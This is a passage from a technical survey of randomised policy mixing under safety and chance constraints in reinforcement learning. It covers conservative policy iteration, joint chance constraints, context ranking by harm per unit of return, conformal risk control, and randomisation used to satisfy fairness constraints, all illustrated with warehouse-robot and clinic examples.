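Setting w = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R) when A is positive. The weight and the guaranteed gain can both be tiny. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, they are 0.00025 and 0.00125. Yet Kakade and Langford report that their general bound is tight at every weight, meaning that on some problems the gain is no larger than the bound.

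The same argument limits how much a small weight can raise the expected harm, if we count harm as negative reward and start from the fallback. Let policy A be the fallback at the pillar, and let the robot take B's move with a small probability w at each step. One wrong move causes a crash, and the robot has two chances to make it, so the first-order estimate of the expected harm is 2w. The exact value is 2w − 2w². At w = 0.05, the estimate is 0.100 and the exact value is 0.095. Neither can be worked out from the harm policy B does alone, which is 0. An operator who plans to mix at every step needs to know how much harm occasional departures from the fallback cause, which can be very different from the harm the optimised policy does alone.

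In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2021), Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues prove tighter bounds and let the weight differ from state to state. Their penalty depends partly on how much the two policies differ on average over the states that the current one visits, so the agent can make a large change in a state it seldom reaches. "Safe" in the title means that the return never falls from one update to the next, not that there is a separate limit on harm. Both methods are hard to extend to large problems, where an agent must approximate values instead of storing one for every state. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither had a version for this setting that kept its guarantee at every update.

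### Choosing among many policies

With two policies, the operator has one weight to set and can test many values. Banijamali and colleagues prove that with many policies, finding the best weights for a step-level mixture is NP-hard if the weights must be the same in every state. This means no efficient algorithm can solve every such problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Their proof uses a problem similar to the pillar example. It has a network of points, some of them linked, and one policy for each point. On the first step, the chosen policy moves the agent to that policy's point. On the second, the agent incurs a cost if the policy it now follows belongs to the same point or a linked one. A step-level mixture draws the two points independently, so its cost is proportional to the probability that they are the same or linked. This probability is quadratic in the weights,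 like 2w(1 − w).

The lowest-cost mixture spreads its weight equally over the largest group of points with no links between them. If that group has k points, the two draws are the same with probability 1/k, and a 1965 theorem by Motzkin and Straus shows that no other weights give a lower cost. An algorithm that found the lowest cost would therefore find the size of the largest unlinked group, and computing that size is a well-known NP-hard problem.

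Searching over all possible policies is easy by comparison, even though there are far more of them, because the agent can choose the best action for the state it is in. Choosing episode-level weights is also easy, because the mixture's expected return and cost are weighted averages of those of the individual policies, so a small linear program can find the best weights under a constraint.

Banijamali and colleagues' approximate method takes a weighted sum of the original policies' occupancy measures and converts it into a policy. The weights must add up to 1, but some can be negative, so the method can move beyond the best available policy in the direction away from the worst. It penalises any negative visit counts that result. The method is always fast, but its guarantee is strong only when the original policies overlap. One version of the overlap condition requires that, for some λ > 0,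 no policy takes any action in any state more than (1 + λ)/λ times as often as another policy.

If λ = 1, for example, no policy takes an action more than twice as often as another. The method can then give the best policy a weight of 2 and the worst a weight of −1 without producing negative visit frequencies. If those policies have costs of 0.12 and 0.15, the combination has a cost of 2 × 0.12 − 0.15 = 0.09, which is lower than either. The fast and slow warehouse policies fail this condition for every λ, because the slow policy never drives at full speed.

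The method needs data only from the original policies while it searches, so nobody has to run an untested mixture to evaluate it. But Banijamali and colleagues minimise a single objective and don't impose a separate constraint on harm.

### One bit of memory

When the constraint limits the probability of a violation, the timing of the draw matters even if the expected cost stays the same. Suppose the robot works each half of a shift either fast or slow, and each fast half always brings one collision. If it draws once per shift, with probability w = 0.2 of working fast, the expected number of collisions is 0.40 and the probability of at least one is 0.20. If it draws separately for each half, the expected number is still 0.40, but the probability of at least one rises to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

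Converting the single draw into one policy doesn't help if the state leaves out what happened in the morning. Both policies reach lunchtime on every shift, so the formula gives a weight of 0.2 again in the afternoon. Adding one bit to the state to record whether a collision has occurred solves the problem. The fast policy always has a collision before lunchtime and the slow one never does, so the robot keeps following the policy it started with and the probability stays at 0.20.

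In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) use this bit to solve the general problem over a fixed number of steps. A *joint chance constraint* requires the whole path to stay inside a safe set with at least a given probability. The bit starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good when the path first leaves the set, so its expected final value is the probability of staying safe. They then give the agent a bonus λ for ending with the bit at 1, and find the best policy for each λ by working backwards from the last step.

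Schmid and colleagues prove that the optimum can be reached by choosing at random between at most two deterministic policies, once, at the start of the episode. As with a limit on expected cost, the optimum lies on the edge of the region that mixtures can reach, where every point is a mixture of at most two deterministic policies. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the range that contains the right λ. It then mixes the policies from the two ends of that range so that the probability of safety exactly meets the requirement. The weights follow the usual formula, with probabilities of safety in place of costs. Each halving of the range also halves the bound on how far the mixture can be from optimal.

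In one simulation, a vehicle tries to stay close to a target for 20 steps while avoiding a restricted area with a probability of 0.9. The new method is compared with an earlier one that adds up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, so it counts a long violation many times. Both methods reach the required safety, but the new one lowers the average total of squared distances from the target from 7,580 to 7,260. When the restricted area is around the target and the required probability is 0.6, the total falls from 5,822 to 4,122.

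Part of this gain comes from what the vehicle does after a violation. The earlier method steers it out of the restricted area as fast as possible, while the new method lets it keep driving through, because the run already counts as unsafe and leaving sooner has no benefit. In a fishery simulation, the constraint requires a 75% chance of keeping the stock above a minimum for 100 steps. The new policy catches 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 for the earlier method, partly by catching whatever remains when the stock is close to collapse.

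Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour potentially "controversial" and warn that an optimal policy may break the constraint deliberately. They consider the problem suited to systems that restart after each run and in which the constraint no longer matters once broken. A warehouse doesn't fit that description. If the operator's only rule is that at most 10% of shifts may include a collision, then once a robot has had one, avoiding more during that shift does nothing to help meet the rule. A limit on the expected number of collisions would still count the later ones.

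The bit is the simplest memory for this purpose. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also allows policies to use other information about the path, because a chance constraint depends on the whole path.

### A different coin in every state

In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) study a limit that applies at every safe state: the agent's probability of leaving the safe region within the next T steps must be at most δ. They prove that some optimal policy tosses a weighted coin between two actions in each state, with the actions and the weight depending on the state. The proof assumes that rewards and movements vary continuously and that the agent never lands exactly on the boundary of the safe region.

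If the agent randomises between two actions in a state and follows the optimal policy afterwards, its risk from that state is the average of the two actions' risks, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the safer action carries a 0.05 risk of leaving the safe region, the riskier one carries 0.30 and the limit is 0.10, the agent can take the riskier one with probability 0.2. When the limit δ is 0, a deterministic policy is enough, because any chance of taking an action with nonzero risk would exceed the limit.

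Computing these coins exactly is intractable in most problems, so Shen and colleagues use a simpler procedure. They train a separate policy for each of a range of randomly chosen limits, then use a linear program to find the best weights, at most two of which need to be positive. As the number of limits grows, the result approaches the best mixture of trainable policies. The mixture beats the best single deterministic policy wherever the graph of return against permitted risk curves upwards. The true frontier is concave, so an upward curve means that the single policies fall short of it, and a mixture closes some of the gap.

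In their first experiment, a point moves towards a goal past two circular danger zones. The deterministic policy goes around both, with a mean reward of 0.87 and a violation probability of 17%. The mixture sometimes goes through the gap between the zones and otherwise stays further away from them. It has the same violation probability, but its mean reward is 1.83. The advantage disappears when the limit on violation probability is about 22%, because the deterministic policy can then go through the gap too.

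Shen and colleagues then test the procedure with four existing learning algorithms in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. On the main task, the mixture gets more reward at the same expected cost only on stretches where the reward curves upwards, and the operator has to train several policies to find them. The mixture's results also vary more, which they attribute to random noise in both trained policies.

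Shen and colleagues' linear program averages the returns and safety probabilities of whole policies, which is correct if the agent draws a policy once per episode, but their implementation draws again at every step. With the two policies from the pillar example, the program would predict no collisions at w = 0.5, but the robot would crash half the time. The Safety Gym results don't depend on the program's prediction, because Shen and colleagues ran the step-level mixture and measured its reward and cost directly. An operator who relies on the program's figures without such a test should draw once per episode. Shen and colleagues list the fixed weight as a limitation and suggest training a neural network to choose the two actions and the weight for each state.

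## Using the fallback only in the riskiest contexts

An operator who knows something about a shift before it starts can do better than choosing between the policies with the same probabilities every time. Suppose the warehouse has four equally common kinds of shift. The fast policy still averages 0.30 expected collisions per shift, but over 90% of them happen on delivery shifts and shifts when visitors tour the building. On every kind of shift, the fast policy returns 100, while the slow one returns 60 with 0.05 expected collisions.

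| Shift | Collisions, fast | Extra collisions over slow | Extra collisions per 100 points gained | Probability of running fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.075 | 1 |
| Day | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.075 | 1 |
| Delivery | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Visitor | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 0 |

At night the fast robot is safer than the slow one, perhaps because it finishes before the morning crew arrives.

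To find the probabilities in the last column, the operator ranks the contexts by how much extra harm the fast policy does per unit of return it gains. The operator then assigns the fast policy to contexts in order, starting with the lowest, until the allowance runs out, and randomizes between the two policies only in the context where that happens.

Running slow on every shift gives an average cost of 0.05, half the allowance. Running fast lowers the cost by 0.03 at night and raises it by 0.03 by day, so doing both leaves the average at 0.05 and raises the return from 60 to 80. Delivery shifts are a quarter of the total, so always running fast on them would add 0.25/4 = 0.0625 to the average. Only 0.05 of the allowance is left, so the robot runs fast on 0.05/0.0625 = 80% of delivery shifts. It always runs slow when there are visitors. The average cost is then exactly 0.10, and the return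 is (100 + 100 + 92 + 60)/4 = 88.

A single coin for all shifts returns 68 at the same cost, and the mixture of careful and slow returns 81.4. The ranking rule lets the robot run fast on 70% of shifts, compared with 20% under the single coin.

The rule assumes that the operator can identify the context before choosing a policy, and that the choice doesn't affect later contexts. If choices do affect later contexts, the operator needs the linear program over occupancy measures instead.

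### Why the ranking gives the highest return

Suppose context i occurs with probability mᵢ. Let bᵢ be the return that the fast policy gains there, which we take to be positive, and hᵢ the extra harm it does. If the robot runs fast in context i with probability pᵢ, then

J = J0 + Σ mᵢ pᵢ bᵢ and c = c0 + Σ mᵢ pᵢ hᵢ.

Choosing the pᵢ is a *fractional knapsack problem*, in which someone packs a bag with a weight limit and may include a fraction of an item. The best method is to pack the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Here, value is return and weight is extra harm.

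An exchange argument proves it. Any context with hᵢ ≤ 0 should have pᵢ = 1, because running fast there adds return and no harm. Among the other contexts, suppose a rule sometimes runs fast in context j but not always in context i, which has less extra harm per unit of return. Lower pⱼ until the expected cost drops by a small amount δ, then raise pᵢ until the cost is back where it was. The return changes by

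δ (bᵢ/hᵢ − bⱼ/hⱼ),

which is positive, so the original rule wasn't the best one. The best rule leaves no such exchange to make. It therefore always runs fast below some point in the ranking and never above it, and, ties aside, it needs a coin in at most one context.

The 20 extra points over the single coin come from changing when the robot runs fast. If it stops running fast on visitor shifts, it avoids 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 expected collisions on each. That is enough to raise the probability of running fast on delivery shifts from 0.2 to 0.8, which adds 4 points to the average return. The other 16 points come from always running fast on night and day shifts.

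If the operator forbids randomization, the best choice is to run fast only in the night and day contexts, for a return of 80. Adding all the delivery shifts would bring the cost to 0.1125, which is over the allowance. With many contexts, finding the best set without randomization is the ordinary knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. But randomization also matters less then, because each context uses only a small part of the allowance.

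The ranking also changes who bears the risk. Under the single coin, delivery crews face 0.10 expected collisions per shift and visitors face 0.20. Under the ranking rule, delivery crews face 0.25 and visitors face 0.05. The operator could also cap expected collisions at 0.15 for each kind of shift. The robot would then run fast on 40% of delivery shifts and 13% of visitor shifts, and the return would be 85.3.

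### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result with the same structure for statistical tests. A test is a rule for deciding from data whether to reject a *null hypothesis* in favour of an alternative. The statistician limits the probability of rejecting the null when it is true and, within that limit, maximises the test's *power*, the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true.

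Each possible result of the experiment is a context, and rejecting the null corresponds to running the fast policy. The extra harm is the result's probability under the null, and the gain is its probability under the alternative. The lemma ranks results by the ratio of gain to extra harm, which is the *likelihood ratio*. The best test rejects the null for the results with the highest ratios and, if necessary, randomizes at the boundary so that the total extra harm reaches the limit.

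For example, suppose the null is that a coin is fair, the alternative is that it lands heads 80% of the time, and the statistician tosses it five times. The probability of a false rejection can be at most 0.05. Five heads has the highest likelihood ratio and a probability of 0.031 under the null, so the test always rejects in that case. Four heads has the next highest ratio, but its probability under the null is 0.156, and only 0.019 of the limit remains. The test therefore rejects after four heads with probability 0.12. This raises the power to 0.38, from 0.33 for a test that rejects only after five heads.

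### Changing an existing policy as little as possible

A hospital may care more about keeping a policy its staff already know than about a measured return. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that agrees with an existing one as often as possible while keeping the probability of a violation within a limit. They call the existing policy the "baseline", a word other papers use for the fallback.

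A violation occurs when the loss reaches a level that the operator sets. In each context, the fallback takes the action with the lowest probability of a violation. The context's *score* is how much switching to that action lowers this probability. Agreement counts equally in every context, so the score alone determines the ranking.

Suppose the existing policy breaks the limit τ and the fallback satisfies it, with an average violation probability of G. By the threshold theorem of Joshi and colleagues, the best policy keeps the existing action in the lowest-scoring contexts and switches to the fallback in the rest. The cut-off is set so that the kept contexts' scores, each multiplied by the context's probability, add up to the margin τ − G, which makes the policy's violation probability exactly τ.

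This policy does not need to flip a coin, because the theorem assumes that no single context has a positive probability. If many contexts share the boundary score, the policy can keep the existing action in just enough of them. In the warehouse, the robot could run slow on a delivery shift whenever the first parcel's serial number ends in 0 or 1. This works as well as a coin flip if serial numbers are unrelated to risk.

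For the robot, maximising agreement with the fast policy also maximises return, because running fast gains 40 points on every shift. The two goals can conflict when the gains differ between shifts. If running fast gained 10 points on delivery shifts and 160 on visitor shifts, it would add less harm per point on visitor shifts, so to maximise return, the robot should run fast on those first. A rule that maximises agreement would still start with the delivery shifts.

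#### Setting the cut-off from data

In practice, the operator has to estimate the scores. Joshi and colleagues fit a model to training data and use it to choose a fallback action and a score for each context. They then take n new cases, the calibration set, and try each observed score as the cut-off, along with the options of always and never switching. For each option, they count the violations V among the n cases and calculate

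(V + 1)/(n + 1).

The algorithm chooses the highest cut-off for which (V + 1)/(n + 1) is at most τ, where V is the number of violations among n cases. Adding 1 to V counts the next case as a violation. With n = 999 and τ = 0.10, the rule allows up to 99 violations. If no cut-off qualifies, the algorithm uses the fallback everywhere and reports the problem.

The guarantee is strongest when the fallback is *exactly safe*, meaning it never causes a violation, so raising the cut-off can only add violations. The expected violation probability is then at most τ for every n, however poor the scores, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable (their order carries no information). Poor scores do reduce agreement. Under some regularity conditions, the shortfall from the best possible agreement is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√n plus a term for how often the fitted score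 puts a context on the wrong side of a cut-off.

Other fallbacks may be riskier than the existing policy in some contexts, because the model chose the wrong action there. Raising the cut-off can then reduce violations, and the usual proof for this kind of calibration, known as conformal risk control, no longer works. Joshi and colleagues prove that for large n the expected violation probability is at most

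τ + C log(n + 1)/(n + 1),

where C doesn't depend on n. They assume independent cases, continuously distributed scores, a fitted fallback strictly within the limit and an existing policy strictly above it. Switching must also reduce violations on average at every positive score, by an amount that doesn't vanish too quickly as the score approaches zero.

The proof depends on how far the cut-off moves in the ranking when one calibration case is left out. If it moves by at most K places, the violation probability changes by at most about 2K/n. As the cut-off rises, the violation count follows a random walk with an upward drift, which rarely stays near the limit for long. The average K therefore grows only as fast as log n.

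The published constant is too large for the bound to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the scores are perfectly accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fallback's margin is 0.05. Then C is about 1.2 million, and the bound allows an excess larger than 1 until n passes 20 million. The actual excess can be much smaller. In a synthetic test with 200 calibration cases and a limit of 0.18, the violation rate was about 0.175 at a setting with an exactly safe fallback and averaged 0.186 across settings without one.

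#### X-rays and exam questions

Joshi and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that picks between the two policies at random, using the same probability in every context. That probability is set from the two policies' violation rates on the calibration set. In their medical experiment, a model uses chest X-rays to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Each combination of action and diagnosis has a loss between 0 and 10.

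If a violation means a loss of at least 7, additional testing never causes one, since its loss never exceeds 6. The existing policy has a violation rate of 4%. To meet a limit of 2%, the method sends 6% of patients for additional testing, which raises the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63. Testing everyone would raise it to 3.42.

The second test sends exam questions either to a small language model (Qwen3-4B) or to a much larger one (Qwen3-32B) that reasons at length before answering. A wrong answer counts as a violation. The score comes from two statistical models that predict each language model's errors from its internal activations.

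| Task | Limit on violations | Actions changed, coin | Actions changed, ranking | Loss or compute, coin | Loss or compute, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, violation at loss 4 | 10% | 22% | 9% | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| X-rays, violation at loss 2 | 10% | 19% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Exam questions | 25% | 91% | 78% | 158 | 138 |
| Exam questions | 30% | 63% | 48% | 115 | 93 |
| Exam questions | 35% | 36% | 25% | 69 | 57 |

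The last two columns give the average loss for the X-rays and, for the exam, trillions of arithmetic operations per question. Both methods came close to the limit in every row.

If each violation counts as a loss of 4, the ranking has an average loss of 0.81, lower than both the existing policy (1.23) and the fallback (1.01). Choosing between the two policies with a single coin can't achieve this, because the expected loss always lies between theirs. The compute savings of 12–19% may be slightly too high, because the formula for compute counts only the model that answers, while the score also needs activations from the large model.

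The advantage of ranking contexts by risk nearly disappears when there is little to rank. In a simplified X-ray task with only two diagnoses and two actions, ranking changed 3% of actions, while a coin flip changed 4%.

### Harm that nobody can observe directly

The X-ray data show what every action would have led to, because the patient has the same illness whatever the doctor does. Often an operator can see only the result of the action taken. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies this problem for a treatment whose outcome is either good or bad.

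A treatment harms a person if the outcome is bad with it but would have been good without it. The *harm rate* is the probability that the rule treats a new person and harms them. Leaving someone untreated can't harm them in this sense, so the fallback has a harm rate of zero and its margin is the whole allowance τ.

Nobody observes the same person both with and without treatment, so the data can't reveal the harm rate even in a very large experiment. They can only limit it. Let μ1(x) and μ0(x) be the probabilities of a good outcome with and without treatment for people with characteristics x. Jin and Egami use the harm function

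γ(x) = min{1 − μ1(x), μ0(x)}.

Anyone the treatment harms would do badly with it and well without it, so the share of people harmed can't exceed either the share who do badly with treatment or the share who do well without it. If 70% do well with treatment and 60% do well without it, at most the 30% who do badly with treatment are harmed, and the true figure could be zero.

The optimal rule ranks people by average benefit per unit of worst-case harm, (μ1(x) − μ0(x))/γ(x). It treats people from the top down, and only those whose average benefit is positive. If the worst-case harm rate would reach the limit τ partway through a group with the same ratio, the rule treats each person in that group with the probability that brings the rate to exactly τ. If the ratio varies continuously, no randomization is needed. The actual harm rate may be below τ, because γ is an upper bound.

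#### A guarantee that survives a bad model

Jin and Egami calibrate the rule on a randomised experiment. They flag people as possibly harmed if they did badly with treatment or well without it. This flags everyone the treatment harmed or would have harmed, but also many others. To limit false flags, the method uses only treated people where 1 − μ1 is estimated to be the smaller term in γ, and only untreated people where μ0 is estimated to be smaller.

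For a new person, let N be the number of people selected in this way, and F the number of those flagged who rank at least as high as the new person. The method calculates

p = (1 + F)/(1 + N)

and treats the person only if p ≤ τ and the estimated benefit is positive. With N = 999 and τ = 0.025, it can treat someone only if F is at most 24.

In an experiment that assigns treatment with equal probability, this keeps the harm rate at or below τ for any sample size, even if the estimates of μ1 and μ0 are wrong. If p were computed from the true harm labels, it would be at most τ with probability at most τ, because the new person is equally likely to have any rank among the selected people. Using the flags instead of those labels can only raise p for a person whom the treatment would harm. As the estimates become accurate, the average outcome approaches the best possible under the worst-case limit.

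A weighted version gives the same guarantee for experiments where the probabilities of treatment are unequal but known. Without an experiment, the guarantee holds only in the long run. It also requires an accurate model of either who receives treatment or the outcomes, and assumes the recorded characteristics account for any link between the two.

In simulations with a harm limit of 0.10 and between 500 and 2,000 people, the calibrated rules kept the harm rate close to the limit, while three other methods went far above it. One had no constraint on harm, and another assumed a relationship between the two outcomes that the simulations were designed to violate. The third is the most informative comparison because it ranked people by estimated γ, as one of the calibrated rules did, but set the cut-off as if the estimates were correct.

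Jin and Egami also apply their method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A good outcome is a belief score below 50 out of 100 after the conversation. The limit on the harm rate is 2.5%, and the test group has 667 people.

| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
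| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Rank by benefit per unit of harm | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Rank by harm alone | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

Treating 2.5% of people at random is a weak comparison, because it is safe even if the treatment harms everyone. The formula d/(d + e) gives a better one. If treating everyone has a harm rate of 3.92%, random assignment could treat 64% of people (0.025/0.0392) and would produce about 21% good outcomes. Ranking people by risk adds about 4 percentage points, but the standard errors on these outcome figures are around 2 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

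### What a wrong ranking costs

Flipping the same coin in every context requires only two estimates of harm, one for each policy, whereas ranking the contexts requires an estimate for each policy in each context. There is less data within each context, and the errors don't average out. If the operator underestimates the harm in a context, that context moves down the ranking, and the operator is more likely to choose the fast policy there.

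Suppose the operator mixes up the figures for delivery and visitor shifts. The robot then runs fast on 80% of visitor shifts and never on delivery shifts. The operator expects a cost of 0.10, but the true cost is 0.20, or about 200 collisions in a thousand shifts. The return is still 88, so it would not reveal the mistake.

Now suppose the operator keeps the wrong ranking but sets the coin's probability by measuring the whole rule's collision rate. The robot can then run fast on only 27% of visitor shifts. This brings the collision rate back to 0.10 and lowers the return to 82.7. With this calibration, the wrong ranking reduces return rather than safety.

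A bad enough ranking gives a lower return than no ranking. If the operator ranked the contexts exactly backwards and calibrated the coin, the robot would run fast on 27% of visitor shifts and on no others. Its return would be 62.7, compared with 68 for the single coin. An operator can check for this by comparing the ranked rule with the single coin on held-out data.

The slow policy isn't exactly safe, because it has 0.05 expected collisions. Calibration in the warehouse would therefore have the weaker guarantee, which allows some excess over the limit and depends on the scores being informative.

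Calibration also assumes that the mix of contexts stays fixed. If delivery shifts rose from 25% to 40% of the total and the other three kinds fell to 20% each, the ranking rule's average harm would rise to 0.13, while the single coin's would happen to stay at 0.10. Jin and Egami suggest giving more weight to calibration cases from contexts that have become more common. This works if the operator knows how the mix has changed and the harm within each context has stayed the same.

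## Meeting fairness constraints by randomisation

A fairness constraint often requires two groups to receive equally good decisions. When one group receives better decisions, an operator can meet the constraint by choosing some of them at random and making them worse.

A hypothetical clinic serves two towns, North and South, and gives each patient a score that estimates their chance of having heart disease. The *base rate*, the share of patients who have the disease, is 50% in North and 36% in South. The scores are *calibrated* in each town, so that, for example, 60% of patients with a score of 0.6 have the disease. A doctor can therefore interpret a score without knowing where the patient lives.

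The scores are more accurate in South. Healthy patients have an average score of 0.12 there and 0.20 in North. This average is the *generalised false-positive rate*, which becomes the ordinary false-positive rate when every score is 0 or 1. The clinic wants the rates to be equal, but it can't improve the scores in North.

### Withholding predictions

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, solve this problem by withholding information. For a random share α of South's patients, the clinic replaces the score with South's base rate, 0.36. The average score of a healthy patient in South is then

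(1 − α) × 0.12 + α × 0.36,

and setting it equal to North's 0.20 gives

α = (0.20 − 0.12)/(0.36 − 0.12) = 1/3.

The formula d/(d + e) again gives the weight on the base rate. The error of South's scores is 0.08 below the target and the error of the base rate is 0.16 above it, so the weight is 0.08/0.24, or 1/3. The base rate brings no gain in return, unlike the warehouse policy that exceeded the limit, and the clinic uses it only to raise South's error to North's level.

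The scores stay calibrated. The clinic gives a score of 36% to every patient whose own score it withholds, and because it picks those patients at random from South's patients, 36% of them have the disease.

Pleiss and colleagues allow any weighted sum of false positives and false negatives in place of the false-positive rate. The method works only if the target is no higher than the weighted sum that results from giving everyone the base rate. For example, if healthy patients in North had an average score of 0.40, South's average would be too low to match it even if the clinic withheld every score in South.

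### Why only one error rate can match

Withholding scores also affects the patients who have the disease. Their *generalised false-negative rate* is the average amount by which their scores fall short of 1. Calibration links this rate to the false-positive rate. Among patients with a score of p, a fraction p have the disease and fall short by 1 − p each, while a fraction 1 − p are healthy and have a score of p each. Both groups contribute p(1 − p). Adding up over all scores gives

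μ × (false-negative rate) = (1 − μ) × (false-positive rate),

where μ is the base rate. The two rates are equal in North. In South, the false-negative rate is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78, times the false-positive rate.

| Scores | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| South, all scores used | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| South, one-third withheld | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Before the change, the scores served sick patients almost equally well in both towns. Afterwards, they serve sick patients in South much worse.

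Pleiss and colleagues prove that, when base rates differ, calibrated scores can satisfy two different constraints of this kind only if every prediction is perfect. Each constraint fixes the ratio between the two groups' false-positive rates, and two different ratios can both hold only if both rates are zero. At the clinic, for example, equal false-positive rates require South's rate to equal North's, while equal false-negative rates require North's false-positive rate to be 1.78 times South's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had earlier proved a theorem for the case of equal false-positive and false-negative rates. Pleiss and colleagues also show that scores that nearly satisfy calibration and two such constraints must be nearly perfect.

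They tested the method on three data sets, with mixed results:

- To predict whether people earn more than $50,000, they equalised false-negative rates between women and men by withholding predictions for some men. This widened the gap in false-positive rates.
- To predict heart conditions in middle-aged adults and seniors, they counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive. The two groups' error costs were already close, so the method changed little.
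- To predict reoffending, they started from COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, and tried to equalise false-positive rates between black and white defendants. This was impossible. Even giving every white defendant the base rate would not have raised their rate enough.

They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weak version of both.

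### Equalised odds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) randomise yes-or-no predictions to satisfy *equalised odds*, which requires false positive and false negative rates to match across groups. Their method does not preserve calibration.

Suppose the clinic uses a yes-or-no test. In North it has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 30%. In South the rates are 10% and 20%. The clinic has to match two rates, so it needs two adjustable probabilities and therefore three policies: report the test result, always report "yes" and always report "no". If it reports the true result for 5/7 of South's patients and otherwise reports "yes" 45% of the time and "no" 55% of the time, South's rates become

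5/7 × 0.10 + 2/7 × 0.45 = 0.20 and 5/7 × 0.20 + 2/7 × 0.55 = 0.30.

But with base rates of 50% in North and 36% in South, a "yes" now means a 78% chance of disease in North and a 66% chance in South. Doctors would therefore have a reason to consider the patient's town when reading the result, which calibration is meant to prevent. When Pleiss and colleagues applied this method to their three data sets, it matched both error rates but lost calibration each time.

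### Levelling down

Both methods make South worse off without helping North, whose predictions stay the same. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) point out that neither group would prefer the randomised system to the original one. North is indifferent, and South prefers the original because its predictions were more accurate.

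If the clinic insists on calibration and can't improve North's scores, it can't avoid levelling down. The base rate and the target determine both of South's error rates, so every calibrated method that meets the target gives South the same two rates.

The objection is weaker when the groups compete. If men and women apply for a fixed number of jobs, worse predictions for men could lead to more offers for women, whereas patients in North gain nothing from a misdiagnosis in South.

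Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting different amounts of information instead. The clinic could run more tests on patients in North, where its predictions are worse, and fewer in South, until the error rates match. It could also vary the number of tests by patient, testing each one until the estimated chance of disease passes an upper or lower threshold, so patients who are easy to classify need few tests.

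They compared tests that vary by group with random withholding on the income data and on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify poor families. For the same average amount of information per person, the tests that vary by group gave both groups lower false-positive and false-negative rates. Random withholding wastes information because it ignores answers the operator has already collected. Varying the amount of information by individual tended to work better still.

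This approach helps the worse-served group only if further tests are available and informative. If the clinic has already run every useful test in North, it can equalise the error rates only by testing less in South. That is levelling down again, although it spares South's patients some tests.

### When a lottery is fair

Random withholding also treats similar patients differently. Two patients in South with the same symptoms might both have a true score of 0.9, but one receives 0.9 and the other 0.36. Noriega-Campero and colleagues object that chance, rather than the difficulty of the case, determines who gets a bad prediction.

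Some philosophers and economists think that a lottery can itself be fair. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Peter Diamond (1967) considers a society that can benefit only one of two people. If only expected total welfare matters, giving the benefit to the first person is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it. Diamond prefers the coin toss because it gives the second person a chance.

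In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided, giving it to neither would satisfy their claims equally but waste the good. A lottery avoids the waste and gives each person an equal chance of getting the good, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for equal satisfaction.

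This argument gives little support to withholding diagnoses. The clinic already has an accurate score for every patient, so accurate scores aren't scarce. South's patients also don't have equal claims to them, because someone with a score of 0.9 loses much more by receiving 0.36 than someone with a score of 0.4 does.

The clinic could also reach the same error rates without a lottery. It could sort South's patients into bands of neighbouring scores and give everyone in a band its average score. The scores would stay calibrated, and widening the bands would gradually raise the false-positive rate from 0.12 towards 0.36. A patient with a score of 0.9 might receive 0.8, but so would everyone else with that score. This would resolve the complaint about luck, but the complaint about levelling down would remain because, as Pleiss and colleagues observe, sharing the burden more fairly wouldn't reduce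 the number of errors.

### Similar people, similar chances

A lottery is easier to defend near a cut-off. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a credit score above 0.50. An applicant with 0.51 gets a loan and one with 0.49 doesn't, although their scores are almost identical. A lottery can give them similar chances of getting a loan.

*Lipschitz fairness* makes this precise. If p(x) is the probability of approving an applicant with characteristics x, then

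|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of applicants. A small L forces the lender to treat people alike even when they differ a lot, while a very large L allows almost any policy. The idea comes from a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues, *Fairness Through Awareness*. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, work out how much return it costs. They study an agent that makes a series of one-step choices between two actions and sees only the reward of the action it takes.

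#### Deriving the cost

One of their examples fits the lender. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and approving an applicant with score x earns x − 1/2 more than refusing them. Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves everyone who scores above 1/2, which earns an average of 1/8 more per applicant than refusing everyone.

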